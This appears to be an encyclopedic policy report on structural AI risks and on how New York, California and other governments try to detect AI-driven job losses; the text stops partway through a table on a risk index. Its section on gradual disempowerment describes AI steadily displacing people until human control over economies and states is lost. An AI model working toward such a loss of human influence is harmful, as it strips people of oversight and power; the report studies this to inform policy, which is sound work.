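# Policy responses to structural AI risks: what governments are advised to do and how similar measures have worked

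## What structural risks from AI are and what governments are advised to do

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that come from the way AI interacts with incentives, power and trust in a society. Even when every system works as its maker intended and everyone acts lawfully and sensibly, the outcome can be one that hardly anyone wanted. For example, two rival states may both rush half-tested AI into their armed forces because each fears that the other will do so first. Governments have long experience with faulty products and crime, but for structural risks they have a good deal of advice, most of it only a few years old, and little evidence of what works.

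### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts classified the risks of AI as either accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, or misuse, in which a person uses a system to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They added structure as a third way of looking at risk. Their test is to ask whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one person had behaved differently, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a criminal had lacked access to the system. If so, the causes of the risk lie in the situation.

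One historical example of a structural risk is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

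Social structures can influence AI, and AI can influence social structures. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, call risks of the first kind "AI risks with structural causes". For example, in 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

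Clarke and Whittlestone's other kind of risk is a "non-AI" risk that AI partly causes. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war could happen without involving any AI system. A regulator that inspects AI products one by one would have no opportunity to notice such a risk.

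Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) defined structural harm more precisely in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They count a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with its developer's intentions) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They judged that such risks often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address, so their plan does not cover them, which leaves much of the work to governments.

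Researchers disagree about how much AI risk is structural. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural, "like climate change". In Krueger's view, hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some shared risk for a large personal benefit. If Krueger is right, the category is so broad that it cannot help a minister budgeting for structural risk decide what to leave out.

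Clarke and Whittlestone had already replied that structure should be treated as a perspective on any risk. The question of what share of AI risk is structural then has no answer, but one can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Clarke later doubted even the two categories, and wrote to a reader that harm comes from bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

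Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind work, replied to Krueger that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger conceded the point but feared the opposite mistake, that the public would think developers need only be more careful. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on African AI policy, still uses the category as a rule of thumb for longer-term problems such as the centralisation of power, but warns that weak protection against immediate harms can make structural problems worse.

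### Trust, power and incentives

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, traces structural risk to trust, power and incentives. Trust concerns whether people, firms and states believe the information they receive and one another's assurances. Power concerns who can control events and who loses that control. Incentives are the gains and losses that push people towards one choice or another. Each driver operates at several levels, from individuals and companies to states and the whole world. The drivers overlap. For example, Kilian classifies a company skipping safety standards because of market pressure under trust, although incentives would seem the more obvious category.

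Kilian also sorts structural risks into three categories by where the trouble starts. In the first, it starts with existing social arrangements. For example, software developers have a strong custom of publishing their work, which can give anyone access to a powerful, poorly tested model. In the second, it starts with an AI system that changes society, as when social media algorithms steer users towards more extreme content. The evidence for this category is weaker than the examples suggest, and Kilian often writes only that such effects are "widely believed". The third category consists of harmful feedback loops, in which effects strengthen their own causes. Kilian admits that the sorting is a chicken-and-egg problem, since each kind of risk sets off the others.

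One of Kilian's loops starts with distrust between states. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. State A doubts that state B will show restraint in its military use of AI.
2. Waiting now looks dangerous, so A puts AI into its strategic defence systems before it has finished testing them.
3. B learns of this or merely suspects it. B cannot inspect secret systems, and must allow for the possibility that the balance between attack and defence has moved against it.
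4. B hurries its own systems into service.
5. A reads B's haste as proof that its first doubts were right, and the next round begins with less trust and more untested systems.

Each round also makes a serious failure more likely, and in a tense period one side could mistake it for an attack. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed, but an adversary could say the same in good faith.

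Kilian sees a similar pattern in the contest over computer chips. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, Western distrust grew, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. A black market followed, and Chinese firms sped up their own chip-making. This reading is plausible, but Kilian does not estimate how much each step contributed, and China had other reasons to want a chip industry. Drawing the loop helps show where to intervene. Agreed limits would act on the second step and inspections on the third.

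### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process with a more extreme outcome. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

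If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most of these roles, that dependence fades, and so does much of the pressure to keep people prosperous and free. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and states face the same competition. The resulting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become irreversible.

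Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can serve any purpose, so the systems will not necessarily hold each other in check through measures such as state regulation of the economy. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, and a state that supports its citizens from AI revenue may have less need to answer to them. Their closest evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be more independent of its population. This is an analogy from a much smaller change, and the replacement of human work across nearly every field is still a forecast.

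*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10% for several risks, including power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. They often gave structural reasons: economies of scale in computing, self-reinforcing advantages, and feedback loops between commercial and political power. The percentages are judgements, not measurements, but their reasons support competition policy, labour protection and public institutions rather than technical safeguards inside AI models.

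### The recommendations

Kilian makes recommendations to governments, as do Kulveit and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, expressly makes none. It surveys what is known, including about resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

| Purpose | Kilian | Kulveit and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues (survey) |
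|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing change early | Foresight research, simulations, wargames, a structural risk index | Measures of AI's share of GDP, major business decisions and popular culture | Incident reports; skill monitoring to flag occupations at risk |
| Limiting AI | Staged pauses in development; limits in safety-critical systems; bans in areas such as nuclear command | Compulsory human oversight; restrictions on AI owning assets; progressive taxes on AI revenue | Outside audits before deployment |
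| Withstanding shocks | Redundancy, backstops, shut-off switches | Institutions that still serve people when they no longer need human labour | Backup systems, unemployment insurance, retraining |
| Changing institutions and incentives | International norms; a body of developers, policymakers and government leaders | Faster and more representative democracy; research on aligning whole systems | Tax credits, public procurement, liability, insurance |

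Kilian argues that nobody can predict specific structural effects well enough to prevent them one at a time, and so advises governments to map the plausible paths and then build systems that can withstand shocks. Redundancy matters because failures spread through connected systems, as in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. Kilian proposes pausing the training of large models at chosen milestones for extra testing, rather than halting it completely, which would ignore the economic incentives. Kilian concedes that all these measures are expensive and slow, and that it is hard to fund measures against a danger nobody can yet see, and suggests proceeding in increments to spread the burden over time.

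Kulveit and colleagues are more doubtful about limits on AI, including those they propose. A limit prevents AI from producing some of its potential value, and the more value is lost, the more a firm gains by evading the limit. Countries that accept limits may also fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps" while people develop something more durable, but say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. More direct democracy might leave a state more exposed to harmful cultural trends, and "ecosystem alignment", their term for keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines in line with human interests, is still a research topic.

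Researchers also disagree about rules that sort AI systems by risk. Kilian regards the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on uses in higher risk tiers, as a relevant model. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, uses complex systems theory to argue that such tiers encourage evasion. A company can split a product into parts or relabel it to stay below a threshold, and the harm moves to where nobody is monitoring it. Paz would have governments treat each rule as a trial, simulate it beforehand, watch how firms respond and revise it. Kilian also wants simulation and gradual adjustment, but Paz's objection applies to almost any fixed threshold, including the milestones at which Kilian would pause.

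Bengio and colleagues find current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Funding is also a problem, because the benefits of resilience spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it is hard to prepare for incidents of an unknown kind.

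### Evidence from comparable settings

Most of these measures may not have a track record on AI for years. Because AI develops faster than researchers can gather evidence on its effects, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Structural harms make this dilemma worse because they build up slowly and have many causes. The firms and regions that adopt AI first also differ from the rest in other ways, so it is hard to compare them fairly.

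Much of the evidence must therefore come from older policy problems that resemble AI problems closely enough to be informative. Bengio and colleagues take many of their examples from hazards unrelated to AI. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital or bank could face similar disruption if it has a backup for its own AI system but none for its supplier's.

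*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX, and identifies mechanisms that preceded all three failures. These cases suggest what to look out for, but because all three ended badly, they cannot show how often organisations with the same weaknesses avoided disaster.

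A quasi-experiment provides stronger evidence because it uses an accident of rules or timing to compare people who did and did not get a programme. For example, a government might offer retraining only to laid-off workers under 50. Workers aged 49 and 51 are otherwise much alike, so the programme probably caused any sudden gap in later earnings at the age limit. A study can also compare a region that adopts a scheme with a neighbour that does not. If employment rises by 6% in the first and 4% in the second, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, provided that employment would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both.

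Even a good estimate of this kind describes only people near the cut-off, in one place and period, and it can miss effects on everyone else, such as jobs that retrained workers take from others. Researchers studying treaties and international bodies seldom have an unaffected group to compare with, so they have to rely on before-and-after figures and the historical record.

Four questions help readers judge how far the results of an older measure apply to AI. Which driver did the measure act on: trust, power or incentives? Whose behaviour did it change? What did the evaluators measure? How does AI differ from the older problem in speed, scale and concentration?

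The first two guard against treating a measure's success in one part of a loop as evidence that it works in another. For example, a scheme may be very good at helping laid-off workers find new jobs without changing employers' reasons for replacing them. The third matters because administrators can count forms filed or meetings held far more easily than harm avoided, and Paz warns that compliance can rise while the harm moves elsewhere.

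AI differs greatly from earlier technologies that displaced workers. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. A programme that took a decade to show results after factory closures might therefore come too late. Earlier machines also mostly took over narrow tasks, which left people to move into more complex work, and retraining schemes depend on such work being available.

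Market concentration may make AI both easier and harder to regulate. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it. A government therefore has fewer companies to monitor or bring to an agreement than in most industries, but each can afford more lawyers and engineers than its regulator.

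## Detecting job losses from AI: New York's layoff form and California's claims tracker

A government that wants early warning of job losses from AI can ask employers why they are cutting staff, as New York State has done since March 2025. Since June 2026, California has instead tracked the occupations of people who claim unemployment benefits. Neither state has found a wave of AI layoffs, but California's result is much easier to interpret than New York's. Both methods miss people whom employers never hired, who may account for most of AI's effect on employment so far.

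### New York's checkbox

Under Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws, large employers must warn workers and officials before they close a site or lay off many people at once. New York usually requires 90 days' notice. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that the state's rule covers layoffs of at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days, and smaller layoffs of at least 25 if those employees make up at least a third of the site's staff. An office with 600 full-time staff could therefore dismiss 150 of them without filing a WARN notice.

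In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information through these notices. In March the department added a checkbox for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology.

In nearly a year the department received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. No employer gave AI as a reason. Those that left the box blank included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have talked about adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

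The number of ticks depends on how many employers cut jobs because of AI and what share of them admit it. If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in twenty of the 162 employers, and all of those employers had answered truthfully, the department would have received about eight ticks. If each of those eight had only a one-in-ten chance of answering truthfully, the chance of the department receiving no ticks would be about 43%. A count of zero could therefore mean either that AI caused few layoffs or that employers didn't report them.

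AI may well have caused very few of the layoffs. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) lists the reasons employers did give, such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. The New York Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey and found very few had laid anyone off because of AI, although many more were using it than a year earlier. Firms have less reason to hide the truth in a survey than on an official layoff notice. Some told the bank they had scaled back hiring because of AI, which the layoff form cannot record.

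Employers also had reasons to leave the box blank. The state never amended the WARN statute to mention the new question, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer it, as National Law Review notes. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, which suggests that even employment lawyers disagree about the rule. The state also does not define "automation" or explain whether AI must be the only cause or one of several. An employer that ticks the box gains nothing and may face awkward questions from staff, unions and the press.

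Some companies have said more elsewhere about how AI affects their workforces. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's latest annual report, which attributes reductions in its workforce to AI, and a memo in which Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink the company's corporate staff. The memo was a forecast, and Amazon's New York layoffs may have had other causes. Still, given that forecast, it is odd that Amazon attributed none of those layoffs to AI.

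A writer who posts as random walker draws the opposite conclusion from the blank forms and counts them as evidence of "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In this view, companies exaggerate AI's role in public but are more careful on a legal document. The argument assumes that employers fear a penalty for a false answer, but New York has given them little reason to fear one.

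### Counting what employers say in public

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a national count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Those cuts made up 21% of all cuts announced in 2026 through November. The monthly number rose sharply again in November after three low months, when insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology companies in citing AI.

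These figures are consistent with New York's because Challenger covers the whole country and counts announcements, which companies can later change, and because the rise came mostly after the first year of New York's form. The incentives also differ, since a company that blames AI for job cuts may look efficient to investors, while one that blames weak sales looks troubled. Challenger's count may therefore be too high and New York's is probably too low, but the size of either error is hard to estimate because nobody checks the stated reasons.

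### How aviation gets honest reports

American aviation has had more success with self-reporting. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots did not want to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

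A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an incident. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing it. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report to punish the sender, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

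Pilots therefore benefit from reporting, with little downside. New York offers employers no confidentiality or protection. It could ask for the reason for layoffs on a separate form, publish only totals and promise not to use the answer against the employer.

The comparison with ASRS has limits. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, but a mass layoff is public and only its cause is in doubt. ASRS is meant to find hazards, and NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. A labour department that wants to count layoffs caused by AI would have to make the question compulsory as well as safe to answer.

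### How California's tracker works

California's claims tracker does not try to determine why employers lay workers off. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, built with the state's Employment Development Department.

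1. A laid-off worker applies for unemployment insurance and chooses their last occupation from a list. Nobody verifies the choice.
2. The researchers give each occupation a score for AI exposure, which estimates how much of the work AI could do or is already doing.
3. They sort claims into high, moderate and low exposure.
4. Each month they count the new claims in each group, take an average over three months to smooth out jumps, and publish the results by education, industry, region and other characteristics.

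Hyman and colleagues calculate exposure in two ways. "Potential" exposure comes from a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, who rated 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. People rated the tasks, and ChatGPT broke ties. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. In a simplified example from the technical appendix, casino cashiers have three equally important tasks: recording sales (1), carrying out sales (0.5) and logging phone calls (0), so their score is 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5.

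"Observed" exposure comes from the AI company Anthropic, which matched conversations with its model Claude to work tasks. An occupation scores highly if its tasks account for a large share of those conversations. When several occupations share a task, the researchers divide its share of conversations equally among them. For example, imagine that 60% of conversations concern recording sales, 30% carrying out sales and 10% logging phone calls. Cashiers do all three tasks, and online merchants do only the first two. Merchants then score 0.45 (half of 60% plus half of 30%), while cashiers score 0.55 because they also get the whole 10% for phone calls. The potential measure reverses the order, with merchants at 1 and cashiers at 0.5.

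An occupation's potential exposure to AI can differ widely from its share of observed AI use. Mathematicians have a potential exposure of 100% but account for only 0.36% of observed use, while computer programmers have a potential exposure of 95% and account for 6.16%. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) uses these cutoffs:

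| Group | Potential score | Observed score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (top 25% of scores) | 0.49 or more | 0.107 or more | Customer service representatives, software developers |
| Moderate (middle 50%) | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 | |
| Low (bottom 25%) | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 | Heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants |

The observed cutoffs are much lower because the observed scores divide Claude's use among all occupations. The choice of the top quarter is somewhat arbitrary. Hyman and colleagues also tried the top 10%, 5% and 1%, which made the spikes sharper but left the overall trend much the same.

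Another weakness is that California's claim forms use an old, coarse list of occupations. One category, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations", includes bookkeepers, tax preparers, stock clerks and sports umpires. The researchers give the category the average exposure score of its jobs, weighted by how many people work in each. That average is 0.533, so everyone in the category counts as highly exposed. Stock clerks, who make up about a fifth of the category, would score only 0.182 on their own.

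### What California has found

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026. On the potential measure, high-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, a difference that is not statistically significant. Using Anthropic's updated measure from March 2026 did not change the overall result.

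Claims did rise among some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in high-exposure jobs went from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from high-exposure jobs rose by more than half and remained elevated. Claims also rose sharply in information and professional services, which employ many software developers.

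AI may have contributed, but the timing raises doubts about how much. Claims peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people claiming benefits had begun to rise several months before the release. Technology firms were also shedding staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were high.

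Hyman and colleagues argue that the pandemic cannot so easily explain why claims were still elevated in 2025 and 2026. They count the comparison between the Bay Area and the rest of California among their strongest evidence, because high-exposure claims in the two places moved similarly before ChatGPT's release. But a slump in the technology industry would also have hit the Bay Area hardest. They present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

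High-exposure claims changed little in October 2026, the latest month reported. Their seasonally adjusted three-month average fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 on the potential measure and from about 65,800 to 64,500 on the observed measure. California Policy Lab regards both changes as ordinary fluctuations. Seasonal adjustment can change whether claims appear to rise or fall. In September, the adjusted figures rose modestly, while the unadjusted average fell by 4.4% on one measure and 9.1% on the other.

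### How large a rise would show

To test whether the method can detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices and examined claims from each employer's former staff. Claims had been steady at around 100 a week, but jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for some weeks. A disproportionate number came from high-exposure occupations. About 58% of the people affected claimed benefits within ten weeks.

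This is good evidence that office workers who lose their jobs do apply for benefits, which many people had doubted, but weaker evidence that the tracker can identify AI as the cause. A software company that laid off the same people because of falling sales would produce the same spike. The researchers also chose the six employers partly based on company statements, which critics of AI-washing distrust.

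A spike in layoffs at one employer may not show up in the state total either. Suppose high-exposure claims normally run at 50,000 a month, close to the current level. Suppose also that all the extra layoffs are in high-exposure occupations and that 58% of laid-off workers claim benefits in the month they lose their jobs.

| What AI causes | Extra claims per month | Rise in the three-month average |
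|---|---|---|
| 3,000 layoffs in a single month | 1,740, once | 580 (1.2%) |
| 3,000 layoffs a month for three months | 1,740 | 1,740 (3.5%) |
| 10,000 layoffs a month for three months | 5,800 | 5,800 (11.6%) |
| 3,000 fewer people hired each month | 0 | 0 |

A rise of 1.2% would be lost among the normal fluctuations. A rise of 3.5% might be too, because the observed measure rose by 3.1% in July 2026 without leaving its usual range. The rise in the third case would be hard to miss. Breaking the figures down by region can make smaller waves of layoffs easier to detect. If all 3,000 layoffs in the first case were in a region that normally had 5,000 high-exposure claims a month, the region's average would rise by 11.6%. California can therefore rule out a very large wave of AI layoffs among people who claim benefits, but several thousand such layoffs could have gone unnoticed.

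### Who is missing from the claims

Unemployment insurance covers people who have lost a job and had earned enough to qualify. A graduate who cannot find a first job usually cannot claim it. The claims figures also leave out self-employed people, including gig workers, so a freelance translator who loses every client to AI does not appear in them. People who quickly find other work, stop looking, or do not qualify because of their immigration status are also left out.

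The gap is especially serious for young people. Hyman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, and another by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which found that employers had disproportionately reduced entry-level staff in occupations exposed to AI. California's claims show no such pattern by age. The tracker's public charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because they file too few claims to show a reliable trend, although their figures can be downloaded.

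These results are compatible. A firm can shrink its junior staff by laying people off, by not replacing those who leave, or by hiring fewer newcomers. Payroll studies capture all three, while unemployment claims reflect only layoffs. If firms mostly stopped hiring, payrolls would shrink without a rise in claims. The New York Fed's survey is consistent with this explanation.

Broader studies have found smaller effects on employment. Hyman and colleagues cite work by the Yale Budget Lab that found no national link between AI exposure and unemployment, and a Danish study that found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI. Both date from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. The evidence so far suggests a limited effect on people who already have jobs and a larger one on people trying to enter exposed occupations. It does not show what will happen as companies hand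 whole jobs, rather than individual tasks, to AI agents.

The exposure scores have limits too. They cover only language models, so a truck driver replaced by a self-driving truck would score low. High exposure can also be good for workers. If AI lets an accountant handle twice as many clients, the employer may need fewer accountants, or may cut prices and attract enough new business to keep them all.

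California also depends on AI companies for both scores. Anthropic supplies the data for observed exposure, and OpenAI staff helped design the potential measure. Both companies have a commercial interest in how useful and how threatening to jobs their products appear. Nothing suggests that they have distorted the figures, and the two measures give broadly the same picture of the state as a whole. But outsiders cannot check Claude's conversation logs, Claude's users are disproportionately software developers, and people who switched to a competitor would disappear from the data. Anthropic can also change its method, as it did in March 2026, or stop publishing. A state that relied on such data for policy would be safer with usage figures from several companies.

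### New reporting laws

Policymakers lack reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, according to a California State Assembly analysis of one of the bills below. Several legislatures are now trying to collect this data from employers.

| Measure | What employers report | Required link to AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether AI played a part in layoffs that need a federal notice | "Related to" the use of AI or another technological change | In force since 1 October 2026 |
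| California SB 951 | Numbers, occupations, tasks and type of AI in mass layoffs, relocations and closures | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or automation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, created and left unfilled | "Due in full or in part" to AI | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in early September |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies | "AI-related" | Before Congress |

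Connecticut's clause, in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), is the simplest. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that employers that must file a federal WARN notice, generally those with at least 100 employees, now have to disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change. This removes two of the doubts about New York's checkbox, because the duty is in the statute and AI need not be the main cause. But an employer can still answer "no" without explaining why.

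California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires much more (text in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, 2026). An employer that lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers already had to give 60 days' notice. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs in whole or in substantial part, the notice must now also give the number of jobs affected, their occupations and locations, the tasks that the employer will automate and the type of system involved. The department must publish a summary every quarter.

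Press reports differ on when this starts. Giella gives July 2027, but the statute sets no date, and California laws of this kind normally take effect on the following 1 January.

SB 951 is much clearer than New York's checkbox, but it still gives employers a reason to understate AI's role. An employer that admits to replacing workers with AI must describe how it did so and put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It can omit both if it decides AI was only a minor factor, and the phrase "substantial part" leaves plenty of room for that decision.

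California could use its tracker to check employers' answers. As in New York, one department receives both the layoff notices and the unemployment claims, but California already has AI exposure scores for its claims. The department could look for employers whose former staff come mainly from high-exposure occupations but whose notices do not mention AI, and ask them why. The prospect of being asked might make other employers more careful, although a mismatch would not prove that an employer had lied.

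SB 951 does little about hiring. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Instead, the department must report by January 2028 on AI's effects on hiring, and may use the report to recommend such a notice.

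New York's AI Labor Information Act would address hiring directly. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), businesses operating in the state would have to send the Department of Labor an annual report if they have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. Each business would estimate how many workers it had displaced because of AI, how many it had hired, and how many previously filled positions it had decided to leave empty. It would also describe how often and for what purposes it used AI, which would give the state a source of information on AI use other than AI companies. Businesses that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day, but would have 90 days to correct the failure.

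In late August 2026, the act's sponsors urged Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Lawmakers were still pressing her on 4 September, *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported. New York governors often receive bills near the end of the year, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). If Hochul signs the act unchanged, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027, but she may negotiate a later date.

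The estimates could be rough. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports a state senator's objection that it is hard to identify AI's effect on a particular job. If a manager leaves a post empty because sales are weak and the remaining staff have AI tools, two honest companies might report it differently. The act does not limit the estimates to jobs in New York, so a national retailer might report national figures unless the department's form prevents it. The department would have to publish aggregate figures, but the act does not guarantee that individual reports will stay confidential or will not be used against the business. Adding such a guarantee would make it more like the aviation system.

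Another New York proposal might make disclosure less likely. The "automation displacement protection act" would give workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition period, during which their employer would have to keep paying them or provide retraining. According to National Law Review, an employer that wilfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Such protection may be worth having, but it would give employers a strong reason to attribute layoffs to something other than AI. Extra benefits for workers would create the same incentive if they depended on a finding that AI had caused the layoff, as American aid for workers hurt by imports depended on a finding about trade.

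US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and one of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, expects it to provide data on hiring and retraining too. A national law would allow comparisons between states and give companies one set of definitions to follow. It would still rely on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs.

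If New York enacts its AI Labor Information Act, the law will do more than the other measures to track jobs that employers leave empty, which are the largest gap. SB 951 does the most to clarify the vague original checkbox. Neither would capture the freelance translator, or a graduate applying to a company that had never filled the post before. For graduates, states could make more use of the wage records that employers already file every quarter for unemployment insurance. These would show whether a company was hiring fewer first-time workers than before, without anyone having to give a reason. Most states do not record occupations in them, so officials would first have to ask employers for each worker's job title.

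## Indices that warn of political and social change

Layoff notices and benefit claims can reveal sudden job losses, but slower changes, such as falling trust or a shift of power from people to machines, are harder to see. Some researchers have therefore proposed indices of AI's wider effects. A government could use an index to forecast trouble, compare how ready countries are for it, or press other governments to act. Older indices have a mixed record in these roles. A model of political instability made good forecasts for about a decade and then got worse. A ranking of pandemic preparedness mostly separated rich, well-run countries from the rest. The World Bank's ranking of business rules mattered so much to governments that some pressed the Bank to change their scores.

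### Kilian's structural risk index

Kilian proposes a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and adding several measures. The index has four dimensions, each with two variables.

| Dimension | Variables | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Acceleration, propagation | How fast AI improves and spreads, and how many people, industries and states can get it |
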